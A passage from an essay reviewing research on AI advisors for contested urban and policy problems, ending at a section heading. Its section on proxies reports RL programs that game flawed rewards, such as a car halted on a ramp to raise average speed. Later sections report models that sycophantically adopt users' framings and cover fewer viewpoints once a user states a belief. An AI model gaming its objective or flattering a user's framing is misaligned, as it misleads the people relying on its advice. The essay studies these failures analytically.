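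Both methods assume that somebody can predict what each plan will do. On many wicked problems nobody can, because experts do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works or what conditions it will face. Robust decision making is a response to this. It looks for options that do tolerably well across many possible futures, and it does not require agreement on how likely each future is. The analyst simulates every plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, finds the combinations in which each plan fails, and revises the plans to cope with them. One common yardstick is regret, the gap between a plan's score and the best score available in the same future. Suppose the committee scores three of its plans out of 100:

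| Plan | City grows | City stays the same | City shrinks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers | 90 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Mixed | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Park | 20 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

A committee sure of growth would build the towers, but an unsure one might prefer the mixed plan, which is never more than 20 points behind the best. If the city does grow, the mixed plan will score 20 points less than the towers, and Pérez-Ortiz accepts that robust methods can be less efficient. Robust methods can also show planners what to worry about. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring how changing monsoonal dynamics and human pressures challenge multireservoir management*, varied the river flows in their Vietnamese model to discover what causes floods. They found that a stronger monsoon and larger differences between years worsened conflicts among water users.

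The table of regrets can't resolve disagreements about values, because the families and the neighbours would fill it in differently. Pérez-Ortiz sorts problems by whether people understand the causes and whether they agree on the aims. She recommends robustness tests where the causes are unclear and Pareto sets where the aims conflict. A fully wicked problem needs both, along with continued monitoring and a way to reverse the decision.

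### A machine-made neighbourhood

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, showed how well a machine can do once it has a score. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from a numerical reward. The aim was a "15-minute city", where residents can reach schools, clinics, shops and work within fifteen minutes on foot or by bicycle. The program places one facility at a time, and when it has finished with the land it receives this reward:

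*reward* = *α* × *Service* + *Ecology*

*Service* measures how many kinds of facility residents can reach in fifteen minutes, *Ecology* measures the coverage of parks and green space, and *α* is the weight on service. The program also laid out new roads on an artificial grid of streets, with a separate reward for their density and connections.

Zheng and colleagues tested the program on two real communities in Beijing, each about four square kilometres, and gave eight experienced planners the same task. None of the planners did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. In one community, Dahongmen, the program beat the best planner by 13.6 per cent on service and 15.4 per cent on ecology. After about two days of training, it produced a plan in under a second, while the planners took 50 to 100 minutes.

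The program won on measures it had been trained on, so a blind test is better evidence. A hundred designers with postgraduate training compared ten pairs of plans, one by a person and one by the program, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference in most pairs, but the program's plans won two pairs with 76 and 85 votes. So the program scored well without producing plans that professionals disliked. Residents did not take part and might have judged differently.

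The weight *α* works much as defenders of stated measures would hope. Zheng and colleagues set it to 2 and asked for more facilities to produce a plan centred on services. They set it to 0.5 and asked for more parks to produce a green plan. The services plan scored 0.71 on service and 0.60 on ecology, while the green plan scored 0.43 on service and 0.89 on ecology. A council could publish both plans with their settings and hold a vote.

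Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves out beauty, hundreds of practical planning rules, land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification. They suggest handling many of these by forbidding the program from making certain moves. That should work for a rule about keeping shops near subway stations, but it is harder to see how it would work for gentrification, because people disagree about whether a neighbourhood is being ruined or improved. The set-up also has a larger gap, because for the real communities the researchers kept the existing roads and housing but treated most of the remaining land as vacant. A shopkeeper already working there does not appear on the map, so the reward cannot include the effect of moving her.

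Later systems have extended the method. *AI Agent as Urban Planner* (2023) uses several learning agents to represent stakeholders and steers them towards consensus. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans land use and public transport together. *Deep reinforcement learning for spatial resource allocation* (2026) redraws school zones. On data from two American districts, it shortened pupils' journeys and evened out the use of schools, but parents who fight over school boundaries often care more about who their children's classmates will be than about either.

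In *Intelli-Planner* (2026), a language model recommends a use for each plot of land, and the reward adds up several measures with equal weights. Equal weights are as much a choice as any others. In *CityPlanner*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier methods work well on fixed formulations but depend on representations built for each task. Their agent reads a description of the task, writes a plan, runs programs that evaluate it, and revises it. It outperformed specialised reinforcement learning and general-purpose language-model agents. A system like this should make it much easier to try a different objective, though somebody still has to write the evaluation programs.

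### Proxies that leave something out

The main objection to optimising a stated measure is that the measure will be wrong and a good optimiser will exploit the error. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and a video game. For each they wrote a "true" reward and at least one flawed proxy, nine proxies in all. Some proxies gave the right things the wrong weights, some replaced the thing that mattered with something similar, and some measured only part of the area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways can push congestion into local streets. The researchers trained programs on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards.

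Five of the nine proxies led to worse results on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. One proxy used average speed to measure how short journeys were. Small neural networks let a car merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp for good. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the car on the ramp never finished its journey. The other four proxies did not lead to worse results, so a flawed measure can still be good enough.

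The pandemic simulator used data from Austin, Texas. Each day the program received test results and could tighten, relax or keep the restrictions, which had five levels. The proxy measured infections and the severity of restrictions, while the true reward also included political backlash. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions early. This kept intensive care units emptier and the average level of restrictions low, but it scored badly on the true reward because the public would face strict rules before seeing any sign of danger.

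A public health official might say that the larger network had found the better policy, because fewer people were seriously ill and the restrictions were lighter on average. People disagree about whether public anger is a harm caused by the policy or only an obstacle to it, and Pan and colleagues settled that question by writing the true reward themselves.

The blood sugar simulator shows the same difficulty more clearly. Pan and colleagues trained a program to minimise a diabetic patient's health risk, and took the true goal to be a low total cost, as it might be for a patient who struggles to pay. The program gave more insulin, which reduced the risk but cost more than it saved. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reversed the roles in a version of the same simulator, making low health risk the true goal and using a proxy that prioritised the cost of insulin. Both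 experiments show that pursuing one goal can damage another, but they don't establish which goal is right for a patient or a health service.

### Why a harder search can do worse

A proxy can be closely correlated with the real goal and still be unsafe to optimise. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their cases, and the harm occurred anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that people choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, since hardly anybody stops on a ramp indefinitely. But an optimiser searches for high scores in any situation it can reach, including those that nobody considered when choosing the proxy.

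A formula from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which concerns training on human preferences, makes the mechanism clear. It splits the reward *r* into a part *q* that people really value and a spurious part *s*:

*r* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)*s*

Here *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward fits the goal. Suppose *a* is one half and a quick search finds three plans, with *q* and *s* values of 4 and 4, 6 and 5, and 7 and 7. Their rewards are 4, 5.5 and 7, so the search picks the plan that people value most. A longer search also finds a strange plan with a *q* of 2 and an *s* of 14. Its reward is 8, so the search picks it, although people value it least of the four. The longer search gives a worse result with the same formula because it reaches a plan that the formula rewards highly but people value little.

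Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy gives a worse true reward than a "base policy", which stands for existing practice. Their base policy for the pandemic imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used. It scored −12.3 on the true reward. A program trained on the proxy, which again omitted political cost, did much worse, scoring −29.6, while one trained directly on the true reward scored −2.7.

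Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy when the program brings about situations that rarely arise under the base policy. The theory sets the penalty in proportion to √(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.44, and one of 0.5 gives 0.87, so a worse proxy requires the program to stay closer to existing practice. In the traffic and blood sugar simulators, the program with the best version of the penalty closed more than four fifths of the gap between the base policy and the ideal. In the pandemic simulator, it closed about a fifth. These figures use the penalty sizes that did best on the true reward, which a city would not be able to check.

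The remedy suits people who think existing practice is tolerable. If a city's housing policy has failed for thirty years, residents may want something no previous council has tried, which the penalty discourages. All of these programs also lacked information about the world beyond their simulators. A modern language model might well notice the car stuck on the ramp and warn its user. It could also report that political cost had been left out, but that would help less, because people would still disagree about whether the omission was a mistake.

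### Four ways to protect Hanoi

The best reply to the objection is to formulate the problem in more than one way. Quinn and colleagues tried this on the Red River in Vietnam, where four large reservoirs produce electricity, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Fuller reservoirs generate more power but have less room to catch a flood. The researchers wrote four formulations of the problem, computed an approximate Pareto set of operating rules for each, and then scored every rule under the other formulations. They also retested the rules on a hundred times as many simulated river flows as they had used to find them.

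The first formulation was meant to be very cautious, as the agriculture ministry wanted. It used a formula in which damage rises steeply once the water at Hanoi passes 11.25 metres, a little over two metres below the top of the dikes. The computer averaged the damage over each of fifty simulated twenty-year periods and minimised the worst average. The resulting rules kept the reservoirs high, which was good for electricity, but several failed to protect Hanoi from a flood of the size expected once in a hundred years.

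The problem came largely from the averaging. A catastrophe that causes a loss of 100 in one year, followed by nineteen dry years, averages 5 a year, the same as a nuisance that causes a loss of 5 every year. The formula therefore did not distinguish rare disasters from constant nuisances. The steep penalty, which the designers had added for safety, mostly made the scores unstable. The method as a whole was a worst-case method of the kind that analysts often recommend for making decisions robust.

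Another formulation used a thousand simulated years and minimised the water level that the river exceeded in only one year out of a hundred. Its rules protected the city in both the original test and the larger one. They also did well on the first formulation's measure of damage, though they produced less electricity. The first formulation's rules would have looked acceptable if the analysts had used no other formulation.

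This answers a good part of the objection. Everyone involved wanted to keep Hanoi dry, and the comparison showed that one formula failed to express that wish. It would also reveal the problem with the car on the ramp once somebody scored the result by journey time. But somebody has to think of journey time, because an omission shows up only if at least one formulation includes what the others leave out.

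The four formulations for the Red River were quite similar. All of them counted electricity, water for farms and floods at Hanoi, and they differed mainly in the attitude to risk they represented. Quinn and colleagues left ecological effects to later work. The computer could choose only among rules for releasing water, so it could not propose higher dikes or fewer houses on low ground. *Exploring distributive justice in water resource allocation* (Rimon, 2023) goes further by using rival formulations to compare ways of writing equality into a water model, which brings the comparison closer to what people fight about. The analyst still chooses the formulations and whom to consult about them.

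### What would settle the dispute

A city could test how much the choice of formulation matters by having the affected groups, rather than the analysts, write the objectives. The families on the waiting list, the neighbours and the shopkeepers would each write one, with technical help, and add any options they thought the city had overlooked. The advisor would optimise each objective and score the resulting plan against all the others. If one plan did tolerably well on every objective, the disagreement about what the problem is would have mattered less than it seemed, and the case for optimising would be strong. If each group's best plan were terrible for another group, better optimisation would not help, and the city would need some other way to decide. The result will probably differ from problem to problem.

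The claim that published weights are easier to contest also needs evidence. Researchers could compare decisions that used a published formula with similar decisions made without one, and count how often the people who stood to lose got something changed. They could also check whether harms missing from the formula were identified before construction began. If hardly anyone reads the weights, or if only developers' lawyers do, the formula protects the public much less than its defenders suppose.

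Some people will refuse to take part in either test. A tenant may hold that her home should not be traded for any amount of parkland. She can explain what she thinks the problem is but will not supply a number, and an advisor that only optimises cannot use her explanation.

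## The case for laying out rival framings

An advisor that lays out framings can use the tenant's explanation without asking her for a number. It can record that, for her, the problem is the loss of occupied homes. It can then show the committee that, if it agreed, it would rule out any plan that demolishes such homes and score only the rest.

The case for laying out rival framings builds on Rittel and Webber's point that the explanation people choose determines the remedy. A council that receives a single analysis may not notice that someone chose an explanation. Supporters conclude that the advisor's first duty is to show the council which framings are available, who holds each one and what each would lead to, while leaving the choice to the council.

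### Frames and worldviews

Donald Schön and Martin Rein gave the classic account of such disputes in *Frame Reflection* (1994). They separated ordinary disagreements, which people can settle by looking at the evidence, from stubborn controversies, in which each side's frame determines which facts that side thinks matter. Homelessness was one of their cases. Someone who blames a shortage of cheap housing will count vacant flats, while someone who blames the closure of psychiatric hospitals will count beds, and both may have their facts right.

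Schön and Rein's remedy is frame reflection, in which people examine their own frame and try to see the situation through their opponents'. They thought nobody could do this from a neutral position, because every description of a dispute already uses some frame. An AI advisor has no neutral position either. Schön and Rein argued from case studies, which can show that people sometimes reframe a dispute but not how often.

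Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology turns a similar idea into a procedure. A group describes its messy situation, then writes several short definitions of what the organisation is for, each from a different worldview. A prison, for example, could be a system for punishing offenders, for retraining them, or for keeping them away from the public. For each definition, the group works out what the organisation would have to do and compares that with what it does now. Retraining prisoners requires workshops and teachers, and the comparison may show that the prison has hardly any. The group then looks for changes that people with different worldviews can accept, even if they never agree about what prisons are for.

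Checkland's procedure is one of the problem structuring methods, a family of techniques that help a group model a situation before trying to solve it. The group usually needs a skilled facilitator and several meetings. A council can arrange that for a new hospital but probably not for every zoning request. This is one reason to want AI that can do some of the work.

### A map of street crime

Rittel had his own tool for this. He conceived the issue-based information system, or IBIS, in 1968, five years before the paper on wicked problems. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or opposes a position. Anything on the map can raise a new issue. Here is a small map for an imaginary town:

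- Issue 1: Why have street robberies risen?
  - Position: The town has too few police (shopkeepers).
    - For: Robberies rose after the town cut patrols.
    - Against: They rose just as much in the next town, which kept its patrols.
  - Position: Young people have no work (youth workers).
    - For: Most of the people arrested were unemployed.
    - Against: Unemployment was higher ten years ago, when robberies were rarer.
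  - Position: Victims are reporting more robberies, but there are no more of them than before (a local statistician).
    - For: The police opened an online reporting page that year.
    - Against: The hospital also treated more stab wounds.
- Issue 2, raised by the shopkeepers' position: What would show that extra police had worked?
  - Position: More arrests (the police chief).
    - For: A robber in custody cannot rob anyone.
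    - Against: Officers can raise the number by arresting people for trivial offences.
  - Position: People go out after dark again (a pensioners' club).
    - For: Fear keeps people at home even when robberies are rare.
    - Against: Fear also depends on what the newspapers print.

The three positions on the first issue lead to different decisions. The shopkeepers want more officers, the youth workers want apprenticeships, and the statistician wants the town to fix its figures before spending anything. The map also separates the first issue, which better evidence could help settle, from the second, which depends partly on what the town cares about. An ordinary list of arguments for and against more police would probably leave out the second issue.

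In practice, maps grow quickly. Rittel admitted that users could get lost in the cross-references, that the system did not show how close a dispute was to resolution, and that bureaucratic clumsiness had hampered several applications. People also had to write every entry by hand.

### What language models can add

A language model can do much of this clerical work. If a shopkeeper writes that robberies are up because the town cut patrols, the model can propose other ways to state the problem and suggest who might hold them. It can also read thousands of consultation responses, sort their sentences into issues, positions and arguments, and record who made each one. Takayuki Ito's D-Agree system applied automatic IBIS extraction to city consultations. Such software can detect when an issue has only one position and prompt the participants for others.

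*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), written for researchers who simulate societies, suggests using language models to ask stakeholders about their goals, generate scenarios that test a problem definition, and imitate the viewpoints of different groups. Few researchers had tried anything like this. Of the 22 studies the paper reviewed, 20 used language models mainly to run the simulated people, one to write code, and one to explain results.

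Other projects generate the range of views directly. *Plurals* (2024) simulates social groups whose members respond to a question. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) has a main model collaborate with other models that represent particular communities, which improved coverage of values by up to 50.3 per cent. Simply prompting a model to be pluralistic was less reliable and often produced a rigid "On one hand" reply.

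A simulated youth worker may not hold the views of any real youth worker. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* warns that models may under-represent minority perspectives and recommends checking their suggestions with the people concerned. Extracting views from a real discussion avoids some of this problem, but models make mistakes there too. *PERSPECTRA* tests models on 3,810 arguments about 100 controversial topics, built from discussions on Reddit and Kialo, a website that arranges debates as trees of pros and cons. The models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misclassified concessions. For example, a resident might write, "Yes, the town cut patrols, but robberies rose next door as well," and a model that misreads the concession could classify this as support for more police.

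### The same few solutions

A model can widen a council's view only if its own range of answers is wide. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) measured how that range changes during post-training, the stage that turns a "base" model, which only continues text, into an assistant. They asked each of 29 models for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the 92,800 answers into 48 topics.

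Post-training made the answers more alike, and larger post-trained models varied even less than small ones. Renewable energy appeared much more often, while social and political approaches and alternative economic systems appeared less often. Peter and colleagues report that the odds of renewable energy appearing in an answer were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small base models. The change in frequency is less dramatic. If a base model mentions renewables in 20 per cent of its answers, the odds are one to four. Multiplying them by 45 gives about eleven to one, or 92 per cent. The topic would then appear in nearly every answer, but less than five times as often as before.

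The narrowing did not always favour the same solutions. Nuclear energy became rarer after post-training in the open models, but it appeared much more often in the answers of four cheap, fast models from leading developers. Peter and colleagues also ran a smaller study of poverty and homelessness, in which universal basic income and retraining became more common and reforms affecting landlords and pensions became less common. They see a general loss of systemic solutions, but the smaller study fits that description less well than the first because universal basic income would be a very large systemic change.

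These results are better evidence of the answer a model gives most often than of the range it can give. A typical prompt asked for one best solution in one sentence, and a model that names renewable energy every time might still list twenty solutions if asked. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* supports this reading. It attributes most of the apparent loss of diversity to post-trained models dropping irrelevant or unhelpful material and giving longer answers that combine what a base model would spread over several, which is hard to do in one sentence.

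Peter and colleagues came close to testing this. They told the four models from leading developers to brainstorm solutions that were as diverse as possible before answering, but scored only the final answers. These became more varied, though alternative economic systems still rarely appeared. A council that wants rival framings would care more about the brainstorm. The study does establish a practical danger, because a councillor is quite likely to type "What is the best way to reduce street crime?" and read a single reply.

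### How many views an answer covers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) offers a standard for the longer answer. It calls a model "Overton pluralistic" if its response includes the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable in public debate.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a test with 1,208 participants chosen to represent the United States population. Each participant gave a short written opinion on three questions out of a pool of sixty, voted on other people's opinions, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented their own view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least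 4. The score for a question is then

*coverage* = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer left out more than half of the viewpoints. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score only to 0.69. The researchers found 17 viewpoints on whether to defund the police, and the models covered between 24 and 71 per cent of them. They found six on gun control, and seven of the eight models covered none. The eighth, OpenAI's o4-mini, covered two, which were held by about two thirds of the participants. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, so it would give that answer 0.66 instead of 0.33.

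Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used a language model to predict how people would rate three newer systems on the fifteen most political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, while o4-mini still led with 0.36. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, but these scores give no reason to expect coverage to improve automatically as models become more capable.

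A model can score low without having hidden anything. People may say that an answer represents them only if it mostly agrees with them, so a fair summary of six positions could disappoint all six groups. The test also measures only answers to the question as worded. One item asks whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, which already frames guns as a contest between laws and rights. An answer could cover every opinion on that question without suggesting another way to see the problem, but an advisor on a wicked problem also has to question the framing.

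### Accepting the user's framing

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested whether models question the framing of a request for advice. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, gave them to eight models, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply simply adopted the assumptions in the request. One longboarder who had nearly been hit by a car wanted to become more fearless. A human adviser said the fear was healthy, while GPT-4o offered strategies for overcoming it. Across all the requests, the models accepted the framing 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people.

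The human figure matters as much as the gap, because people who ask for advice have often framed the problem correctly. An advisor that disputed every request would be exhausting. Cheng and colleagues also found that instructing GPT-4o to challenge the framing lowered its score but didn't help much, because its challenges were superficial. So an advisor could pass a test like this and still miss the one assumption that deserved a challenge.

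*FIGS* (2026) applied the measure to a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and found that it could not separate sound advice from flattery. When the researchers varied the style of delivery, the framing score was high even for replies that reached the correct conclusion. The 90 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that models tend to work within the request than that they are wrong to do so. The requests behind that figure were also all about personal matters. A councillor's request about robberies is likely to contain more contestable assumptions, but a study of personal advice can't show the size of the effect.

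*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to public debate. The researchers broke the comments in 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims, grouped these, and checked how many of them a model's answer included. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. Mundada and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are not typical of any city, but this matters less than in a survey because the study compares two answers to the same thread. The result is a problem for an AI advisor whose main job is to show people what they have left out, since it does that job worse for users who have already made up their minds.

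The wording of a request also affects the reply. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. "I think we need more police" may therefore get a narrower reply than "Do we need more police?" A council could reduce the effect by having its staff submit every request as a neutral question, although whoever wrote the question would still choose how to frame the problem.

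*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes that a better advisor would mark a contested view as one of several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence, and change its position only for a reason. The advisor should revise the map if the shopkeepers produce figures showing that the next town cut its patrols after all, but not if they merely repeat themselves more angrily. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result, but researchers could test each part of it.

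### Who chooses the framings

The main objection to this position is that choosing which framings to list also frames the problem. The street crime map gives three explanations for the robberies but does not mention guns, drug laws or the design of the streets, and a reader may assume that there are no other explanations. Bias is also harder to notice in a map than in a single recommendation, because the map looks like a survey of the field rather than somebody's opinion.

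Supporters can reply that people can correct a map. The council can publish it, keep it open to changes, and invite anyone whose framing is missing to add it. It can also compare the map with what people say when they haven't seen a list. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold. Suppose that residents hold five framings and the model lists eight, of which four match. Its coverage is 80 per cent because it missed one of the residents' framings, and its validity is 50 per cent because residents don't hold four of the framings it listed.

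Validity is needed as a second measure because a model can raise its coverage by listing every framing it can. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to give a wider range of views, uses a judge to check whether a response contains at least one perspective that matches the user's. That test is sensible for such a model, but it does not penalize padding. Validity should not be the only test either, because a framing that no resident has thought of may be the most useful one listed. The advisor could label such a framing as its own suggestion instead of attributing it to a group.

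*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds that the comparison depends on who proposed the views and who judged them relevant. The reply therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. For example, a council that surveys only homeowners will get a map that closely matches homeowners' views but may miss those of other residents.

### Weak claims and slow decisions

Laying out rival framings can also make a weak claim look as good as a strong one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Under the second condition, a false belief counts as reasonable if enough people hold it.

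On a question about gay conversion therapy, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found thirteen viewpoints among the participants. The models covered between two and five of them, which is a poor result by the main score. But at least 82 per cent of the participants held one of the covered viewpoints, and many people would say that the models were right not to give a dozen small groups equal space.

IBIS is a partial answer because it attaches arguments to each position. If the hospital's records show a sharp rise in stab wounds, the statistician's position stays on the map with a strong objection beneath it. The advisor should also say how good the evidence is for every factual claim. It can report that a group holds a refuted explanation, but it should not present that explanation as still plausible. Assessing evidence works less well for framings that differ mainly in values. No hospital record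 can refute the pensioners' view that the town should care about fear, and giving such framings equal standing seems right.

The remaining concern is delay. Each framing takes time to explain, and the robberies continue while the committee reads. Because a wicked problem has no stopping rule, the advisor can never report that the map of framings is complete. Anyone who benefits from the present arrangement can ask for one more, which could give a developer or a police union a respectable way to stall.

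The best reply is that a map can sometimes speed up a decision by revealing an action that makes sense under several framings. Repairing the street lights might deter robbers and would probably bring some pensioners out after dark, so the town could do it at once and keep arguing about patrols. Often no such action exists. The council then has to set a deadline for reasons unrelated to the map, and some councillors will want the advisor to say which framing it finds most convincing.

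### A trial with committees

Most of the evidence so far concerns what models write, but the case for laying out rival framings depends on what people do after reading it. Researchers could study this by giving the same planning dispute to many real committees. Some would receive an AI analysis of the question as the council first put it, some would receive a map of framings made by a language model, and others would receive a map made by a facilitator who had interviewed the people affected.

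The researchers would then record how long each committee took and whether it considered an option outside the original question. They would also ask the people affected whether they recognised their own account of the problem in the committee's reasons. If committees with either map took longer but considered the same options as committees without one, the case for this position would be weak. If only the facilitator's map changed the discussion, the method would be sound but the models not yet good enough at it. If both maps worked, councils would have a cheap way to do what now takes several workshops.

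A committee might also consider every framing carefully and then adopt the one that suits its own members. The trial could detect this by comparing the committees' choices with those of the people affected, but it could not show which group should choose.

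## The case for deferring to a public process

Some people think the public should decide what to do about wicked problems. If such a problem has no correct answer, nobody can defend a decision by proving it correct, but the people who made it can still show that everyone affected had a fair hearing and that the decision resulted from that hearing. On this view, an AI advisor should help people take part and then leave the decision to them.

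Deferring to a public process is meant to make a decision legitimate, so that even the people who lose by it have reason to accept it. A family that wanted homes on an empty site may accept a park if the city heard its case, answered it and counted its vote. The family has much less reason to accept a park that was chosen because a consultant's formula scored parks higher.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American medicine. In the early 2000s, the rules for allocating donated kidneys counted a patient's time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether this treated older patients unfairly and ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a ten-variable formula, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took twenty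 years. It still produced a stated measure to optimise, so deferring to the public changes who writes the objective without ruling out optimisation.

### Advocates and facilitators

The American planner Paul Davidoff (1965), in *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning*, denied that a city has a single public interest for its planners to serve. He wanted them to work for particular groups, much as lawyers work for clients. Planners Network's *Advocacy and Community Planning* (2007) summarises his argument that planners should "represent and plead the plans of many interest groups", especially minorities. He complained that official participation programmes usually left citizens reacting to the city's plan, whereas a group with its own planner could propose another. He also did not want planners to hide their values, and wrote in the 1965 paper that the planner "should be an advocate for what he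 deems proper".

According to an editors' note in a later reprint of Davidoff's article, Frances Fox Piven raised the radical objection that poor people needed power rather than plans. She thought they would win more by bargaining for themselves than by working through professionals.

On Davidoff's model, every group would have its own AI advisor. The families' advisor would draft a housing plan and look for errors in the neighbours' traffic figures, and the neighbours' advisor would do the reverse. This would cost far less than hiring a planner for each group. *Habermolt* (2026) applies the idea to individuals. An AI representative deliberates for each person, because people have limited time to read, write and return as a discussion develops.

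Such a representative may not shift its position when the person it represents would. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a small test in which twenty people discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The distance between those who had hunted for jobs and those who had not fell from 2.59 to 0.60 on the researchers' scale. Simulated versions of the same people closed about a third as much of the gap in two set-ups and about two thirds as much in another. On the reasoning task, the simulated groups made the opposite error and agreed too much. The hiring test was too small to establish the size of the error, but it is a reason to keep the real participants in the discussion.

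From the 1980s, another group of theorists developed communicative planning, which holds that good planning depends on fair discussion among the people affected. John Forester, in *Planning in the Face of Power* (1989), wanted planners to correct misinformation, explain jargon and warn poorly organised groups early enough for them to respond. Patsy Healey, in *Collaborative Planning* (1997), hoped that people who share a place but understand it differently could build a common account of it. Judith Innes, in *Consensus Building* (2004), traced that practice to negotiation and mediation. A mediator asks what people need as well as what they demand. A shopkeeper who demands parking, for example, may really need somewhere for a van to unload before nine.

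On this model, a single AI advisor would act as a facilitator for everybody, rather than as an advocate for one party. An advocate may leave its opponents to find the weak points in its client's plan, but a facilitator that did this would be cheating. The same behaviour could therefore be aligned in one role and misaligned in the other. Most experiments so far have tested facilitators.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

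The best-known of these comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator that communicates with each person privately and looks for a statement the whole group can endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like this:

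1. Each member of a group of about five writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model, trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly, writes sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the sixteen.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the exercise to produce several winners.
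5. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each participant writes a criticism of the selected statement. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

The rule, called the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs. Suppose that five people are discussing whether to close a high street to cars, and the system predicts these rankings:

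| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Close it | Cars in the morning only | Keep it open |
| 2 | Keep it open | Cars in the morning only | Close it |
| 1 | Cars in the morning only | Close it | Keep it open |

If the system counted only first choices, the compromise would come last with one vote. In pairwise comparisons, it beats both closing the street and keeping it open by three to two, so it wins. The method also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model can easily write the same statement six times in slightly different words.

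### What happened to the groups

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, they randomly picked a member of each of 75 groups to act as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the amateur mediator's 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

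The more interesting result is that people's opinions moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated one another's opinions. But Tessler and colleagues saw similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the private mediation may have contributed more to it than the AI did.

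The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the British population for an online assembly on nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But they left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears, and the machine does not check facts. If participants are misinformed, its summary could represent their views fairly and still repeat their errors.

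Independent researchers have mostly extended or criticised this work rather than replicated it. The participants did not choose the questions, which is an important gap for wicked problems. A language model generated the questions from 175 examples, and the original researchers vetted them. A participant who thought the voting age was a distraction from bad schools could write that down, but the group would still be discussing the voting age.

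A facilitator that can change the question has a different weakness, because it may remove the part that people disagree about. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025), in *From Divergence to Consensus*, tested language models in group chats. When someone rejected a proposal, the model chose one of five strategies, one of which was to adjust the question to make it "more agreeable or clearer". Clarifying a question is useful, but making it more agreeable carries this risk.

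### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

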